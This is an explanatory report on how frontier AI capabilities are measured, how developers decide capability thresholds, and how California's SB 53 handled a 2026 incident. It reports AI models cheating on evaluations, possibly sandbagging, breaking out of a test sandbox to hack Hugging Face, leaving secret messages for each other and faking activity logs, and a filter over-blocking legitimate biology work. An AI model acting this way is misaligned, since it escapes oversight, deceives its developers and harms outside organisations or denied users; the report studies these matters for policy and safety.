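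The full title of the report adds that these capabilities "are getting harder to measure", and the pace of progress helps to explain why. Newsroom America says that horizons on METR's original chart double every four months. At that rate, a collection whose longest tasks are four times the best model's horizon will last only about eight months. Each replacement needs longer tasks, and someone has to spend days on each task to find out how long it takes. Human time also becomes harder to use as a unit once models beat the people who set the standard, because the best available people may not finish the tasks that would separate one model from the next.

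Scoring is also difficult. METR's older tasks had clear answers that a computer could check, but some of the new ones depend on judgment. Newsroom America describes two of these. In one, models designed new AI evaluations, and METR's researchers considered none of them useful. In the other, models scored philosophical arguments and did worse than people. These tasks are probably closer to a researcher's daily work, but each result depends on an expert's opinion, which is slow to get and hard to reproduce.

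This affects the ECI too. Epoch AI looked for a recent acceleration in AI progress and found it in three measures, all concentrated in programming and mathematics. Developers have focused their training on those subjects, partly because a computer can check the answers, and evaluators favour them for the same reason. A score built mostly from such tests may therefore overstate progress in other subjects.

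### Testing for dangerous abilities

A biosecurity official can't tell from general scores whether a model could help somebody make a pathogen. The easiest way to find out more is to ask the model expert questions. Two widely used sets in biology are the Virology Capabilities Test and LAB-Bench, which cover factual knowledge and short problems. Leading models outperform experts on tests of this kind, according to *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026). But experts wrote the questions in technical language, and a novice may not know what to ask or notice when the answer is wrong.

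For hacking and AI research, evaluators can test much more of the job. They give the model a computer, a goal and a set of tools, and let it work through many steps on its own. METR's collection includes cybersecurity tasks and RE-Bench, a set of machine learning research tasks. Because the real work also happens on a computer, the test can be quite similar to the activity people worry about, although it may lack the defenders that a real company's network has.

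An uplift trial is the most direct test when a person has to do part of the work. Evaluators randomly assign people to work with or without the model, and the difference in how well they do is the uplift. Trials can also compare two models. METR's *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026) describes a pilot in which participants had eight working hours to make a training script run faster, with help from either Claude Opus 4.6 or the newer Claude Fable 5. Those with Fable 5 took about 4.4 hours to reach the level the others reached in eight, a speed-up of 1.8 times. The pilot covered only one task, but it measured how much more the better model helped people, which a benchmark score does not.

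### A trial in a real laboratory

Hong and colleagues ran the largest public uplift trial of laboratory biology. Between June and August 2025, 153 people with very little laboratory experience spent up to 39 four-hour sessions in a real laboratory in Cambridge, Massachusetts. The team randomly assigned 77 of them to use the internet and the leading models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, and the other 76 to use only the internet. The developers' safety classifiers, which block dangerous requests, were switched off, so the trial tested what the models could contribute rather than how well the safeguards worked.

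The participants attempted five tasks that together imitate building a virus from its genetic sequence: handling pipettes, growing cells, assembling DNA, producing a virus that is harmless to people, and measuring RNA. Nobody gave them a protocol or taught them to use the equipment. They had to choose their materials from an inventory that included irrelevant ones. The people who assessed the samples didn't know which group each sample came from.

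The main outcome, which the team had registered in advance, was completing the three core tasks: growing cells, assembling DNA and producing the virus. Very few people in either group completed all three.

| | With AI models | Internet only |
|---|---|---|
| Core tasks: rate the team assumed when planning | 40.4% | 18.8% |
| Core tasks: forecast by experts and superforecasters | 27.0% | 12.0% |
| Core tasks: actual result | 5.2% (4 of 77) | 6.6% (5 of 76) |
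| Growing cells alone: actual result | 68.8% | 55.3% |

The difference on the core tasks was not statistically significant (P = 0.759), and neither was the difference on any single task. This is only weak evidence that the models did not help, because with just nine successes the trial could have missed a large effect. The 95% interval for the ratio of success rates ran from 0.24 to 2.62, which does not rule out that the models more than doubled the success rate. Hong and colleagues calculated that the trial had only a 36% chance of detecting a doubling in the odds of success.

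Other results point to a modest benefit. The group with AI had higher success rates on four of the five tasks and grew cells successfully about six days sooner. The team also divided the work into 22 steps, and for 21 of them, more people completed the step in the AI group than in the group without AI. Pooling all the tasks in a statistical model gave a best estimate that AI made success on a typical task 1.4 times as likely, with an interval from 0.74 to 2.62. The team chose this pooled analysis after seeing how few people had finished, so it deserves less weight than the main result.

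Participants' chat logs suggest why the benefit was small. The models gave participants usable instructions for growing cells, but often gave them wrong sequences and materials in the DNA task. About 40% of the AI group never uploaded a picture to the model. People who used the models more did no better at growing cells, and both groups rated YouTube as the most helpful resource. Some of the difficulty was probably with skills that are easier to learn by watching, such as keeping cells free of contamination.

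The trial can't show how much later models would help. Most of it used models that were available in June 2025. GPT-5 became available about two weeks before the end, and Claude Opus 4.1 four days before. METR estimated GPT-5's time horizon at a little over two hours, and that of Claude Mythos Preview, which it added to its results in May 2026, at 16 hours or more. Those estimates are based on software tasks, and help in a laboratory may not have grown as much. But better models, or tools built for biology, could fix the mistakes that the trial's models made with DNA sequences. Hong and colleagues warn against using their result as an estimate of the worst case.

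It is also weak evidence about a complete attempt to make a weapon. The team supplied the laboratory and materials and simplified some of the tasks, which made the work easier than it would be for a real attacker. But participants could use the models only during sessions, after four hours of general training in how to prompt them, and a determined person could spend much longer learning to use them well.

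### What a score can and cannot establish

Elicitation means getting a model to show its full ability in a test. Evaluators who do it badly will underestimate the model. METR therefore starts with a small practice set of tasks, where it chooses the software around the model and fixes failures unrelated to ability. It then runs the main test and afterwards checks whether the model was allowed to write enough text to finish.

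The test set-up can change how a model ranks. With a large allowance for thinking, Claude 3.7 Sonnet scored 2.22 on Ho and colleagues' scale, compared with 1.97 for Claude 3.5 Sonnet. If thinking time accounts for about half of that gain, as Epoch AI's tests suggested, the same weights would score about 2.10 with thinking turned off. That is below o1-mini, which Claude 3.7 Sonnet outscores with thinking on. This setting alone would also move Claude 3.7 Sonnet out of the "capable" group in the earlier classifier example, which included models within 0.3 of the best.

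Scores can also be too high if test questions and answers leak into the training data, because the model may then remember the answers instead of working them out. It is hard to tell from outside whether this has happened. Opus 4.6 had a horizon of 11 hours and 59 minutes on all of METR's tasks, but only seven hours and 11 minutes on the tasks that METR keeps private. A leak could produce such a gap, but METR concluded that the high scores were probably genuine and that a handful of tasks had made a large difference. Anthropic told METR that it had not trained on the public tasks, and the gap came almost entirely from RE-Bench, whose tasks involve optimization, which Opus 4.6 is especially good at.

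Some models cheat, for example by exploiting a flaw in the scoring program. METR searches for such runs automatically and has people review them before it publishes a result. A model may also recognise that it is being tested and behave differently, or deliberately do worse than it could, and evaluators can't tell this from the score alone.

Even an accurate score may not show how well a model does ordinary work. METR's tasks are self-contained and come with clear instructions, while most jobs depend on colleagues, past conversations and knowledge of the project. *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Kelly Hong, 2026) tested six models on real tasks from Epoch AI's own work. None met the standard Epoch expects of an employee, including the two models with the highest ECI scores. *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) makes a similar point using OpenAI's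 and Google's data on their internal use of AI. At an 80% success rate, the time horizons predicted from ECI scores were 33 times as long as those OpenAI found in its own work, and 41 times as long as Google's. The size of that gap is doubtful, because the predictions come from one set of tests and the companies' figures come from quite different work, but the direction agrees with METR's finding that AI agents do worse on messier tasks.

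A success is stronger evidence than a failure. If a model completes a hacking task, and nobody finds a leaked answer or a shortcut, it can complete that task. If it fails, the cause may be a missing tool, a poor prompt or too little time. It may also be bad luck, since a model that succeeds on 10% of attempts will fail six times in a row about 53% of the time (0.9⁶). A failure is better evidence that the model can't do the task when skilled evaluators have tried many approaches and given it plenty of time.

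Test failures also go out of date quickly. Claude Opus 4.5 failed every attempt at the RE-Bench task of training a small chat model with reinforcement learning, but Opus 4.6, which came out two and a half months later, succeeded every time.

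## How developers decide that a capability threshold has been reached

Developers use results like these to decide which safeguards a model needs. Their safety policies describe dangerous abilities in words and set out precautions for any model that has them. Someone at the company then decides whether the test results match the description. The evidence often doesn't settle the question, but the developer has to act anyway.

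### The three frameworks

Anthropic rewrote its *Responsible Scaling Policy* in February 2026 and had revised it four more times by July. Version 3.4 (2026) has four thresholds. Two cover chemical and biological weapons (called CB-1 and CB-2 in Anthropic's reports on its models), one covers AI systems that could sabotage high-stakes work, and one covers AI that automates research. For each threshold, Anthropic lists its own plans separately from its recommendations for the whole industry. It won't commit to following those recommendations unilaterally, arguing that the world could end up less safe if careful developers paused while others went ahead.

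OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) sets thresholds, called High and Critical, for three kinds of ability: biological and chemical, cybersecurity, and AI self-improvement. According to The Decoder, OpenAI tracks a danger only if it is plausible, measurable, severe, novel, and immediate or irreversible. Even a serious danger therefore has no threshold if nobody knows how to measure it.

OpenAI began rewriting this framework in summer 2026 (Constantin 2026, *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach*). In July, OpenAI models had broken into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, and in August a newer model, Astra, came close to the Critical threshold for cybersecurity. OpenAI still used the existing levels when it classified Astra on 1 September. Later that month, in *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, it argued that developers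 should have to document a model's safety before continuing any frontier reinforcement learning run. It was still working on a framework for this.

Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework (third version, September 2025) calls its thresholds critical capability levels. The company also sets alert thresholds on its tests, meant to warn it before a model reaches one of these levels.

### What the biology thresholds say

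*OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, a critique from the website AI Lab Watch, quotes OpenAI's High threshold for biology. It can be set beside the two in Anthropic's policy:

| Threshold | Who gets the help | What they could do with it | Compared with |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, CB-1 | People with a basic technical background, such as an undergraduate science degree | Make or obtain, and deploy, weapons "with serious potential for catastrophic damages" | No baseline given |
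| OpenAI, High | "Novice" actors, meaning anyone with a basic relevant technical background | "create known biological or chemical threats" | Tools available in 2021 |
| Anthropic, CB-2 | A well-resourced team, for example one with millions of dollars and recent PhDs | Design and deploy a novel weapon that could do as much harm as COVID-19, or more | A world with only the best AI models of 2023 |

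Anthropic's CB-1 threshold and OpenAI's High threshold describe much the same kind of person getting much the same help. Anthropic requires that the model "significantly help" and OpenAI requires "meaningful counterfactual assistance", but neither company quantifies how much help that is. The critique calls OpenAI's biology threshold unclear and its High threshold for cybersecurity "pretty vague".

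Whether a model reaches a threshold also depends on the baseline. OpenAI compares a model with the tools available in 2021, so the model can cross the threshold even if a rival's product already gives novices the same help. The laboratory trial by Hong and colleagues compared AI users with people who had the internet of 2025, so its result can't be applied directly to either company's threshold.

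A model reaches Google DeepMind's first level for biology when its help to attackers with low to medium resources adds to the expected harm, on a severe scale, in scenarios the company has worked out in advance. Evaluators therefore have to judge the likely harm as well as what the model can do.

CB-2 sets a much higher standard than the other two thresholds in the table. The model must substitute for one of the world's leading specialists (Anthropic suggests there may be hundreds) throughout the project, from design to release. A model that made the team ten times faster would not reach the threshold if the team still needed the specialist for one essential step.

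### From a scenario to a decision

A developer starts with a threat scenario that specifies who the attacker is, what they want to make, and what stops them today. For CB-2, the obstacle is the shortage of specialists. Evaluators can't test this scenario directly, because that would mean developing a new weapon. Instead, they choose safer tasks that need some of the same skills and treat the results as indicators.

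In November 2026, Anthropic decided to release one model under two names (*Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2*, 2026). Fable 5.2 has strong safeguards and is open to everyone, while approved organisations can apply for Mythos 5.2, which has looser safeguards. In tests for the release, teams used the model on two scenarios, one about bacteriophages (viruses that infect bacteria) and one about rare earths, and graders scored their reports.

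In *Fable and Mythos 5.2*, the writer Zvi Mowshowitz (2026) quotes the results. Thirteen of the 16 participants in the first scenario and 14 of the 16 in the second said they couldn't have finished within 16 hours without the model. Graders estimated that reproducing the reports without it would take 15 working days, up from 8.4 for Claude Opus 5.5, which had come out seven weeks earlier. But no report from any model so far had scored above 3 out of 10 for feasibility. The model also cited papers with little bearing on the problem and overrated the novelty of small changes to existing work.

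Anthropic has no formula for combining such results. Under its policy, the company's experts draft the risk assessment and colleagues criticise it. The chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer, the employee in charge of the policy, then make the final decision. The board's approval is required only when the assessment relies heavily on the argument that competitors' models already pose similar risks.

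Anthropic decided that Mythos 5.2 had not reached the CB-2 threshold. Mowshowitz agreed because the improvement was modest, but he wanted to know what higher number would have changed the decision. He also doubted that the method would give advance warning of a sudden jump in capability when someone finds a way around the failures that now limit these models.

That doubt seems well founded. If a project has five necessary steps and the model is good at only four, getting better at those four makes little difference, but improving at the fifth could make a large one. Until then, a test score might rise slightly with each release and give little warning of the jump. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), published in August, lists a similar problem among the limitations of its separate assessment of sabotage by AI, noting that the relevant abilities "might change suddenly with scale".

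The last step is to choose safeguards. For a model at CB-1, Anthropic promises at least its existing "ASL-3" protections, which include classifiers that block dangerous requests and measures against theft of the model. At CB-2, it plans to extend protections of that strength to more kinds of use. But it had already put expanded biological safeguards on Fable 5, 5.1 and Opus 5.5, none of which it judged to have reached CB-2. Declaring that a model had reached CB-2 might therefore change little in the product. The larger effect would be that Anthropic would have to discuss whether it met the industry standard, which calls for security strong enough to stop well-resourced attackers from stealing the model.

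Extra safeguards can also block legitimate work. In August 2026 Anthropic changed Fable 5's filter to block about 85% fewer biology requests, because it was stopping too much of this work (Constantin, 2026, *Anthropic loosens Claude Fable 5's biology safeguards*). Anthropic kept the blocks on areas such as virology and toxicology.

### When to test: effective compute as a timer

Thorough tests take weeks of expert work, so a developer needs a rule for when to repeat them. The first frameworks used effective compute, which is training compute adjusted for better methods. Anthropic's 2023 policy called for a full assessment after every fourfold increase, or after three months of post-training improvements. OpenAI's first framework, also from 2023, used a twofold increase, and Google DeepMind's first, from 2024, used a sixfold one.

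If training compute grows fivefold and methods become three times as efficient each year, effective compute grows 15-fold a year and quadruples in about six months. If efficiency improves tenfold a year, which is Epoch AI's best guess, effective compute quadruples in a little over four months. The company used its estimate of effective compute to decide when to test a model. If the estimate was wrong, the company tested too early or too late, but nobody used the estimate to conclude that a model was dangerous or safe.

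Anthropic also wanted a safety margin, so its tests were meant to trigger while a model was still a sixfold increase in effective compute away from a dangerous ability. With a new assessment after each fourfold increase, a model that narrowly avoided triggering one test would be tested again before it could develop the ability, with a factor of 1.5 in effective compute to spare.

The sixfold margin would have required Anthropic to predict how one particular ability grows with scale, and scaling laws are least reliable for such predictions. Reviewing its first year under the policy, Anthropic admitted that its tests in one domain had not been designed to establish the margin, and that it could not make this kind of prediction confidently with its techniques. It had also finished one round of tests three days late, and some tests had left out basic elicitation methods such as letting the model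 reason step by step. In October 2024 it dropped the fixed margin and extended the testing interval from three months to six, because the shorter interval had led to rushed testing.

Anthropic's current policy doesn't use effective compute as a trigger. Anthropic publishes a Risk Report covering all its released models every three to six months. It must also publish a separate analysis when it releases a model "significantly more capable" than those it has already analysed. For some models that it uses only internally, the analysis is due within 30 days of Anthropic deciding that they pose significantly greater risks. A model with better post-training and almost no extra compute can now trigger a new analysis, which fits the evidence on reasoning models. But somebody has to judge what counts as significant, and there is no longer a numerical threshold that requires them to do so.

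### Crossed, ruled out, or neither

A test can indicate that a model has crossed a threshold, indicate that it has not, or be inconclusive. Suppose a company considered a model dangerous if it at least doubled a novice's chance of success. If the whole confidence interval for the ratio of success rates were above two, the company could conclude that the model had crossed the threshold. If the whole interval were below two, the company could conclude that it had not. In the trial by Hong and colleagues, the interval included values above and below two, so neither conclusion would have been justified. The whole interval was below three, so with a threshold of three the company could have concluded that the model had not crossed it.

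In May 2025, Anthropic activated ASL-3 safeguards for Claude Opus 4 as a precaution, although it had not found that the model crossed the threshold. Version 2.2 of its *Responsible Scaling Policy*, then in force, allowed it to use ordinary safeguards only if a model was "sufficiently far away" from the thresholds. The tests in the model's *System card* included uplift trials, attempts by experts to draw out dangerous help, virology problems, and tasks on evading the checks that DNA suppliers run on orders. After these tests, Anthropic could not rule out that Opus 4 gave people the level of help that required ASL-3.

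OpenAI did much the same in biology. In June 2025, its executives expected coming models to reach High, according to Fortune (2025). The following month, ChatGPT agent, a version of ChatGPT that can browse the web and use a computer, became the first model OpenAI classified as High in biology. OpenAI called the classification a precaution and said it had no definitive evidence that the model could help a novice cause severe biological harm.

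OpenAI's finding about Astra changed within a month. Under OpenAI's framework, a model is Critical in cybersecurity if, for example, it can find and exploit previously unknown flaws in many well-defended systems without human help. In *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026), published on 7 August, OpenAI wrote that it "cannot rule out" that Astra has reached this level. It based this conclusion on a few days of tests and expert assessments. OpenAI paused internal work with Astra that didn't meet stricter security rules, and began monitoring the model's reasoning wherever it acted as an agent, including during training.

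On 18 August, OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* still described the evidence that Astra had reached the Critical threshold as preliminary. On 1 September, *Path to Astra* announced that more evidence and further tests had led OpenAI to conclude that Astra met the threshold, the first of its models to do so. The early precautions made sense despite the uncertainty, because waiting until 1 September would have meant 25 more days of internal work with a Critical model under weaker controls.

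The decisions on Anthropic's 2026 models are harder to classify. In September, Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5.5 stated, "we treat Opus 5.5 as having CB-1 capabilities". This describes how the company will handle the model, and fits both being sure of the capability and merely being unable to rule it out. For CB-2, Anthropic reasoned that Opus 5.5 differed only modestly from Mythos 5.1 and still had several weaknesses that had kept that model below the threshold.

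But Anthropic had judged Mythos 5.1 to be short of CB-2 only "with some uncertainty". Under the 2025 rule, a model had to be well below a threshold to avoid the stronger safeguards, and Mythos 5.1 evidently was not. Anthropic used expanded safeguards anyway, which makes this less worrying. Still, judging a model "not CB-2" in 2026 is a weaker claim than "ruled out" would have been in 2025.

### Are these thresholds measurements?

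Capability thresholds describe specific dangers, so they can distinguish a model that is good at hacking from one that is good at biology, which a FLOP total can't do. They can also work when a model's FLOP total is secret. Nobody outside Anthropic could tell whether Opus 4 was above the American compute threshold, but Anthropic strengthened its safeguards because of what the model did in tests.

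Deciding whether a model has reached a threshold still takes judgment. The tests produce numbers, such as 3 out of 10 or 15 working days, but the finding depends on how a person reads phrases like "significantly help". Two careful experts could see the same results and disagree. *Anthropic Releases Responsible Scaling Policy v3.0 with New Safety Roadmap* reports that Anthropic admitted the thresholds had proved "far more ambiguous" than expected. In February 2026, Anthropic wrote that ruling out its threshold for automated AI research required assessments "more subjective than we would like". *Section 2*, an outside summary of the Mythos Preview system card, notes that the rewritten policy puts less emphasis on ruling thresholds in or out and more on the overall risk.

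Better numbers would be of limited help. Anthropic's threshold for automated research already includes one, requiring AI progress to run at twice its earlier rate, plausibly because of automation. In the policy's example, compute and efficiency each triple in a normal year, so effective compute grows ninefold. Twice that rate means two years' progress in one, or an 81-fold gain. In July 2026 Anthropic clarified that a steady overall rate would not meet the threshold, even if progress would have been far slower without AI.

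In November, according to Mowshowitz, METR estimated that AI was speeding up research inside Anthropic by about 1.9 times, and possibly by as much as three. Mowshowitz thought Anthropic should have declared this threshold crossed, but Anthropic did not. METR's estimate measures the speed of research work, and doubling that speed doesn't necessarily double progress in what models can do. The dispute is therefore partly about which quantity the threshold should use, and more precise data wouldn't resolve that.

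The company that decides whether a threshold has been reached also has a financial interest in the decision, and it can change the threshold's wording. In May 2025, the same month it activated ASL-3, Anthropic stopped requiring ASL-3 security to withstand sophisticated insiders. It reasoned that the threats in question didn't depend much on employees stealing the model. A year later it changed the CB-2 threshold from assisting "moderately resourced expert-backed teams" to substituting for world-leading specialists. Anthropic called this a clarification, according to ConductAtlas' *RSP v3.3 CB-2 Threshold Clarification*. Two weeks later it released Mythos 5, which it judged to fall short of CB-2, although it thought the model could significantly help well-resourced attackers if the safeguards were removed. Under the older wording, the model might have crossed the threshold.

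The AI news site gentic.news argues that the gap between what evaluators can measure and what the threshold describes also biases decisions towards "not crossed". This is plausible for CB-2, because nobody will run the test that would prove a model had crossed it, while any weakness in the safer tests counts as a reason to think the model hasn't.

Still, developers don't seem to simply pick the convenient answer. OpenAI declared its own unreleased model Critical, and Anthropic accepted the burden of ASL-3 when it could have argued that Opus 4 was safe. Mowshowitz, who is often critical, thinks most of Anthropic's decisions have been good, but he complained in *Claude Opus 4.6* that the process was breaking down and might get the next important case wrong. Staffing also affects these decisions. The Financial Times reported that OpenAI had disbanded its preparedness team in July 2026, which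 OpenAI disputes (Constantin 2026, *OpenAI preparedness team*).

Outside review is still limited. Anthropic's policy requires it only when a Risk Report leaves out important information and covers a model that has crossed the automated-research threshold, although the trust that helps oversee the company can request a review at any time. Before the release of Opus 5.5, METR (2026) spent ten working days testing the model's ability to do AI research, using five tasks. METR took no payment, but Anthropic could review and edit the summary before METR approved it. METR said its work "was not meant to verify" whether Anthropic had complied with any particular threshold.

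## What happened when compute thresholds met real cases

A little over six months after California's SB 53 took effect, OpenAI's models broke into another company's systems, and OpenAI did not have to report it. The law's text and the state's own explanation point to a cause other than the 10²⁶ compute threshold, which a critic of such thresholds might blame.

### The Hugging Face incident

In July 2026, OpenAI was testing its models' hacking ability with their usual safeguards reduced or switched off. The models left the test environment and gained unauthorised access to Hugging Face's systems, apparently to find the answers to the test. KQED's *How OpenAI's Models Escaped Their Sandbox and Slipped Past California's AI Law* points out that OpenAI had told the models to hack, but not to attack another company.

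The models were GPT-5.6 Sol, which was already available to the public, and a more capable model that OpenAI had not released. Bloomberg counted three models, according to KQED. The California Assembly's *Frontier Artificial Intelligence and the Future of Cybersecurity* (2026), a background paper for a hearing on 10 August, quotes a Politico report that the models took 17,600 hacking actions between 9 and 13 July. Hugging Face stopped the intrusion before OpenAI had connected it to OpenAI's own tests. Hugging Face announced the breach on 16 July, and OpenAI acknowledged its role on 21 July.

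Other developers then found similar cases. Kyla Guru of Anthropic said at the hearing that the company had reviewed 141,000 of its test logs and found three cases in which its models had got into the systems of real organisations (CalMatters transcript, *Assembly Standing Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection*, 2026). Meta also disclosed an incident. SB 53 didn't cover any of these, according to the local news site Mission Local.

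### Why SB 53 did not apply

The documents mainly support the explanation that the incident was not of a kind the law covers. Two other possible explanations are that the models used less than 10²⁶ FLOP and that the law does not apply to models in testing.

Under the California Legislature's *SB 53* (2025), a developer must report any "critical safety incident" involving its frontier models to the Governor's Office of Emergency Services. The law recognises four kinds:

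| Critical safety incident under SB 53 | The Hugging Face incident |
|---|---|
| Someone accesses, changes or steals a frontier model's weights without authorisation, resulting in death or injury | No known death or injury |
| A catastrophic risk materialises and causes harm | No known harm near the law's scale of more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or $1 billion in property damage |
| The developer loses control of a frontier model, causing death or injury | Loss of control, but no known death or injury |
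| A frontier model deceives its developer to get round controls or monitoring, outside an evaluation designed to elicit this, in a way that shows materially increased catastrophic risk | Arguable |

The models' behaviour closely resembled what lawmakers had worried about. The law's definition of catastrophic risk specifically includes cyberattacks that a model carries out without meaningful human oversight, and models that evade their developer's control. But for most kinds of incident, the law requires a report only if there is also physical injury or enormous damage. OpenAI would have had to file a report if its loss of control over a frontier model had injured even one person.

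Jonathan Snow, a deputy director at the emergency office, told the hearing that the incident "did not meet the threshold" for reporting. "Threshold" is ambiguous here because the law also has a compute threshold. But a spokesperson for the office later told Mission Local that the law was not meant to cover every cybersecurity incident at an AI company. That explanation was about the type of incident, and neither official mentioned training compute.

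KQED gives a further reason, that the law expressly excludes the kind of safety evaluation OpenAI was running, but the statute's exclusion is narrower. It applies only to the fourth kind of incident and only to evaluations designed to elicit deception, while OpenAI was testing for hacking.

The state's conclusion is also most open to doubt for the fourth kind. In late August, METR and Redwood Research, another AI safety organisation, published an investigation of the incident. Mission Local reports that some of the AI agents had left secret messages for each other and faked parts of their activity logs. Faking logs looks a lot like deceiving a developer's monitoring. The state would still have had to decide whether this showed "materially increased catastrophic risk", a phrase the law leaves open to interpretation. Snow testified before the investigation came out, so the office may not have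 known about the faked logs.

The models being in testing doesn't explain much, because GPT-5.6 Sol was already public and the reporting duty doesn't depend on release. The law's definition of catastrophic risk covers development as well as deployment, and the state's reporting form must record whether an incident involved internal use. However, a developer doesn't have to publish a transparency report until it deploys a model, and a model partway through training may not count as a frontier model until its total training compute passes 10²⁶ operations.

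OpenAI hasn't published how much compute it used to train either model, so outsiders can't tell whether they were above the threshold. But even without the threshold, the incident would not have been reportable under the state's reading, because nobody was hurt.

A comparison with SB 1047, an earlier bill that Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed in 2024, supports this. SB 1047 also used a threshold of 10²⁶ operations, together with a cost test. Its sponsor, State Senator Scott Wiener, who also wrote SB 53, told Mission Local that SB 1047 would have covered the Hugging Face incident. If Wiener is right, the important difference between the two bills was their safety and reporting rules. In his veto message, Newsom had instead criticised SB 1047 for focusing on the largest and most expensive models.

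A report under SB 53 might not have revealed much anyway. It only has to include the date, the reasons the incident qualifies, a short description and whether the incident involved internal use, and the state doesn't have to publish it. OpenAI voluntarily disclosed more and gave outside investigators access, but it limited them to 18 days of activity, and they agreed not to examine how well its safeguards had worked.

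### What the incident says about compute as a proxy

The incident is good evidence of what the models could do, since they succeeded against a real company, but we can learn little from it about whether training compute would have predicted this. If GPT-5.6 Sol was trained with more than 10²⁶ FLOP, the compute threshold correctly covered a dangerous model, and the law failed at a later step. If it was trained with less, the threshold did not cover it.

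A single confirmed miss would disprove the claim that every model with this ability is above 10²⁶, but it wouldn't show how many other capable models are below that figure, or how many models above it are harmless. To find out, a regulator would have to give the same tests to models on both sides of the threshold, including the many that get no news coverage.

Known incidents are also a biased sample, because they come from companies that looked for problems and disclosed them. KQED noted in July that several developers, including Google DeepMind and xAI, had not disclosed any similar incidents, but that doesn't mean they had none. Anthropic's review found three cases in 141,000 logs, or about one in 47,000. That rate depends heavily on how Anthropic set up its tests and what the models tended to do in them, so it is not an estimate of how many models have the ability.

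An earlier dispute under SB 53 also had little to do with compute. In February, Fortune (2026) reported a complaint by the Midas Project, a watchdog group, about OpenAI's GPT-5.3-Codex. OpenAI had treated the model as reaching its "high risk" threshold for cybersecurity. The group alleged that OpenAI had released it without the safeguards against misaligned behaviour that its framework required. OpenAI disputed this. SB 53 requires large frontier developers to follow their own published frameworks, so the argument was about what OpenAI had to do once a model reached its capability threshold.

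### Proposed changes in California

In August, OpenAI became the first major developer to ask California to strengthen SB 53, a law it had once opposed. According to *OpenAI wants California to toughen the AI law it once fought* (Constantin, 2026), the company wants the law to cover frontier models during training and evaluation. It also wants developers to be required to monitor these models for serious incidents, which it defines as conduct that could bypass another organisation's security controls and compromise its confidential information.

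This definition would probably cover an attack like the one on Hugging Face, even if no one was injured. It might not cover a model that takes over a public website without exposing any confidential information, or one that fakes its logs but stays inside the company's network. Once the law covers incidents without injuries, whether a developer has to report one could depend on the 10²⁶ compute threshold, because SB 53 only encourages developers to report incidents involving smaller models. Anthropic says that most of its 2026 models are below that threshold, so it might not have had to report its three cases even under the wider definition.

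Governor Newsom ordered a review in September, and *Governor Newsom's nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger* (Governor of California, 2026) announced its recommendations on 18 November. California's Government Operations Agency wrote them with advice from four outside experts and the state's emergency office. The recommendations would expand incident reporting and require independent safety testing at all stages of training, development and deployment. They would also let the state order a dangerous model shut down in an emergency and cap the use of AI to design its own successors.

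The recommendation to expand incident reporting fits the view that SB 53's definition of an incident was too narrow. Testing at every stage would address the gaps before release. The announcement's main recommendations don't include a new compute figure, but they do include mandatory baseline standards for all AI companies. Read literally, this would cover companies whose models were trained with far less than 10²⁶ FLOP. Legislators would have to decide whether "all" includes a small firm with one modest model. Newsroom America's *Newsom's AI Safety Recommendations Draw Backing as Becerra Pledges January Action* (2026) reports that Governor-elect Xavier Becerra has promised to move quickly on legislation after taking office in January.

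*Trust but Verify* (2026), a Carnegie Endowment report published eight days before the recommendations, treats SB 53 as a way to gather evidence for later laws. On that view, missing the summer's incidents was a serious failure even though they caused no injuries, because lawmakers could have learned from them. The report calls on California to make sure the government gets enough information about serious incidents.

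The Department of Technology separately reviews the 10²⁶ figure each year. According to the State of California's *Report Section 22757.14 of the Business and Professions Code*, the review is meant to keep the definitions in line with technological developments, scientific literature and accepted standards. The mention of scientific literature allows the department to consider how well compute predicts capability, which is not on the law's list of factors.

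The department can only advise. According to a September 2025 California Assembly analysis, legislators narrowed the bill to meet opponents' concerns by dropping provisions for models below the compute threshold and removing the Attorney General's power to adjust the definitions. The legislature therefore has to pass a new law to change the threshold, even if the evidence against the current one is strong. The legislature acknowledged in SB 53's opening findings that models from smaller companies, or from behind the frontier, may one day pose catastrophic risks and require further legislation.

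### The dispute over 10²⁵ and 10²⁶

Since June 2026, Anthropic has proposed a threshold of 10²⁵ FLOP for large developers. In December, it disclosed that most of that year's Claude models had used less than 10²⁶ FLOP. This strengthened the case for the lower threshold, because a law set at 10²⁶ could miss frontier models. The proposal would regulate more of Anthropic's own models and many of its competitors' models.

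David Sacks, a former AI adviser to the Trump administration, objected on 30 November to a proposed threshold of 10²⁵ FLOP. *David Sacks Warns Proposed 10²⁵-FLOPs AI Threshold Could Raise Costs* (EconoTimes, 2026) reports his statement that leading models use roughly 10²⁷ FLOP, about 100 times the threshold. He argued that the rules would therefore reach smaller firms and independent developers, who could afford the costs less easily than established companies.

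Sacks's figure is about right for the largest known training run, but not for leading models in general. Epoch AI estimates that GPT-6 Astra used 9.4 × 10²⁶ FLOP, 94 times the proposed threshold. Anthropic says some models that advanced the frontier in 2026 used less than 10²⁶ FLOP, less than ten times the threshold.

Lowering the threshold tenfold, from 10²⁶ to 10²⁵ FLOP, would only about double the number of models covered by the end of 2028, according to the median forecasts in *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count*. The ratio was much higher in mid-2025, when Epoch AI counted 33 models that had probably passed 10²⁵ and only a few had passed 10²⁶. It falls as training budgets grow because a larger share of the models above 10²⁵ also pass 10²⁶.

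Commentators have disagreed about whether any models exceeded California's 10²⁶ threshold when the state adopted it. Brookings wrote that none did, and that the threshold was several orders of magnitude above current training runs. Carnegie Endowment (2025) wrote in October that outside analysts thought a few models had passed it. The evidence favours Carnegie, since Epoch AI estimated that Grok-3, released in February 2025, was above 10²⁶, and Llama 3.1 405B had come within a factor of three of it in 2024.

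These counts are of models, while Sacks's objection is about companies. A rough cost estimate helps show which companies could reach the thresholds. A training run of 10²⁵ FLOP takes about 5.6 million hours on one H100 chip at half its peak speed. If a chip rents for $2 an hour, that run costs about $11 million, and a run of 10²⁶ FLOP costs about $112 million. These figures leave out salaries and failed experiments. Still, a well-funded start-up could pass the lower threshold, and more firms will be able to as computing gets cheaper. Most independent developers who train a model from scratch could not afford to.

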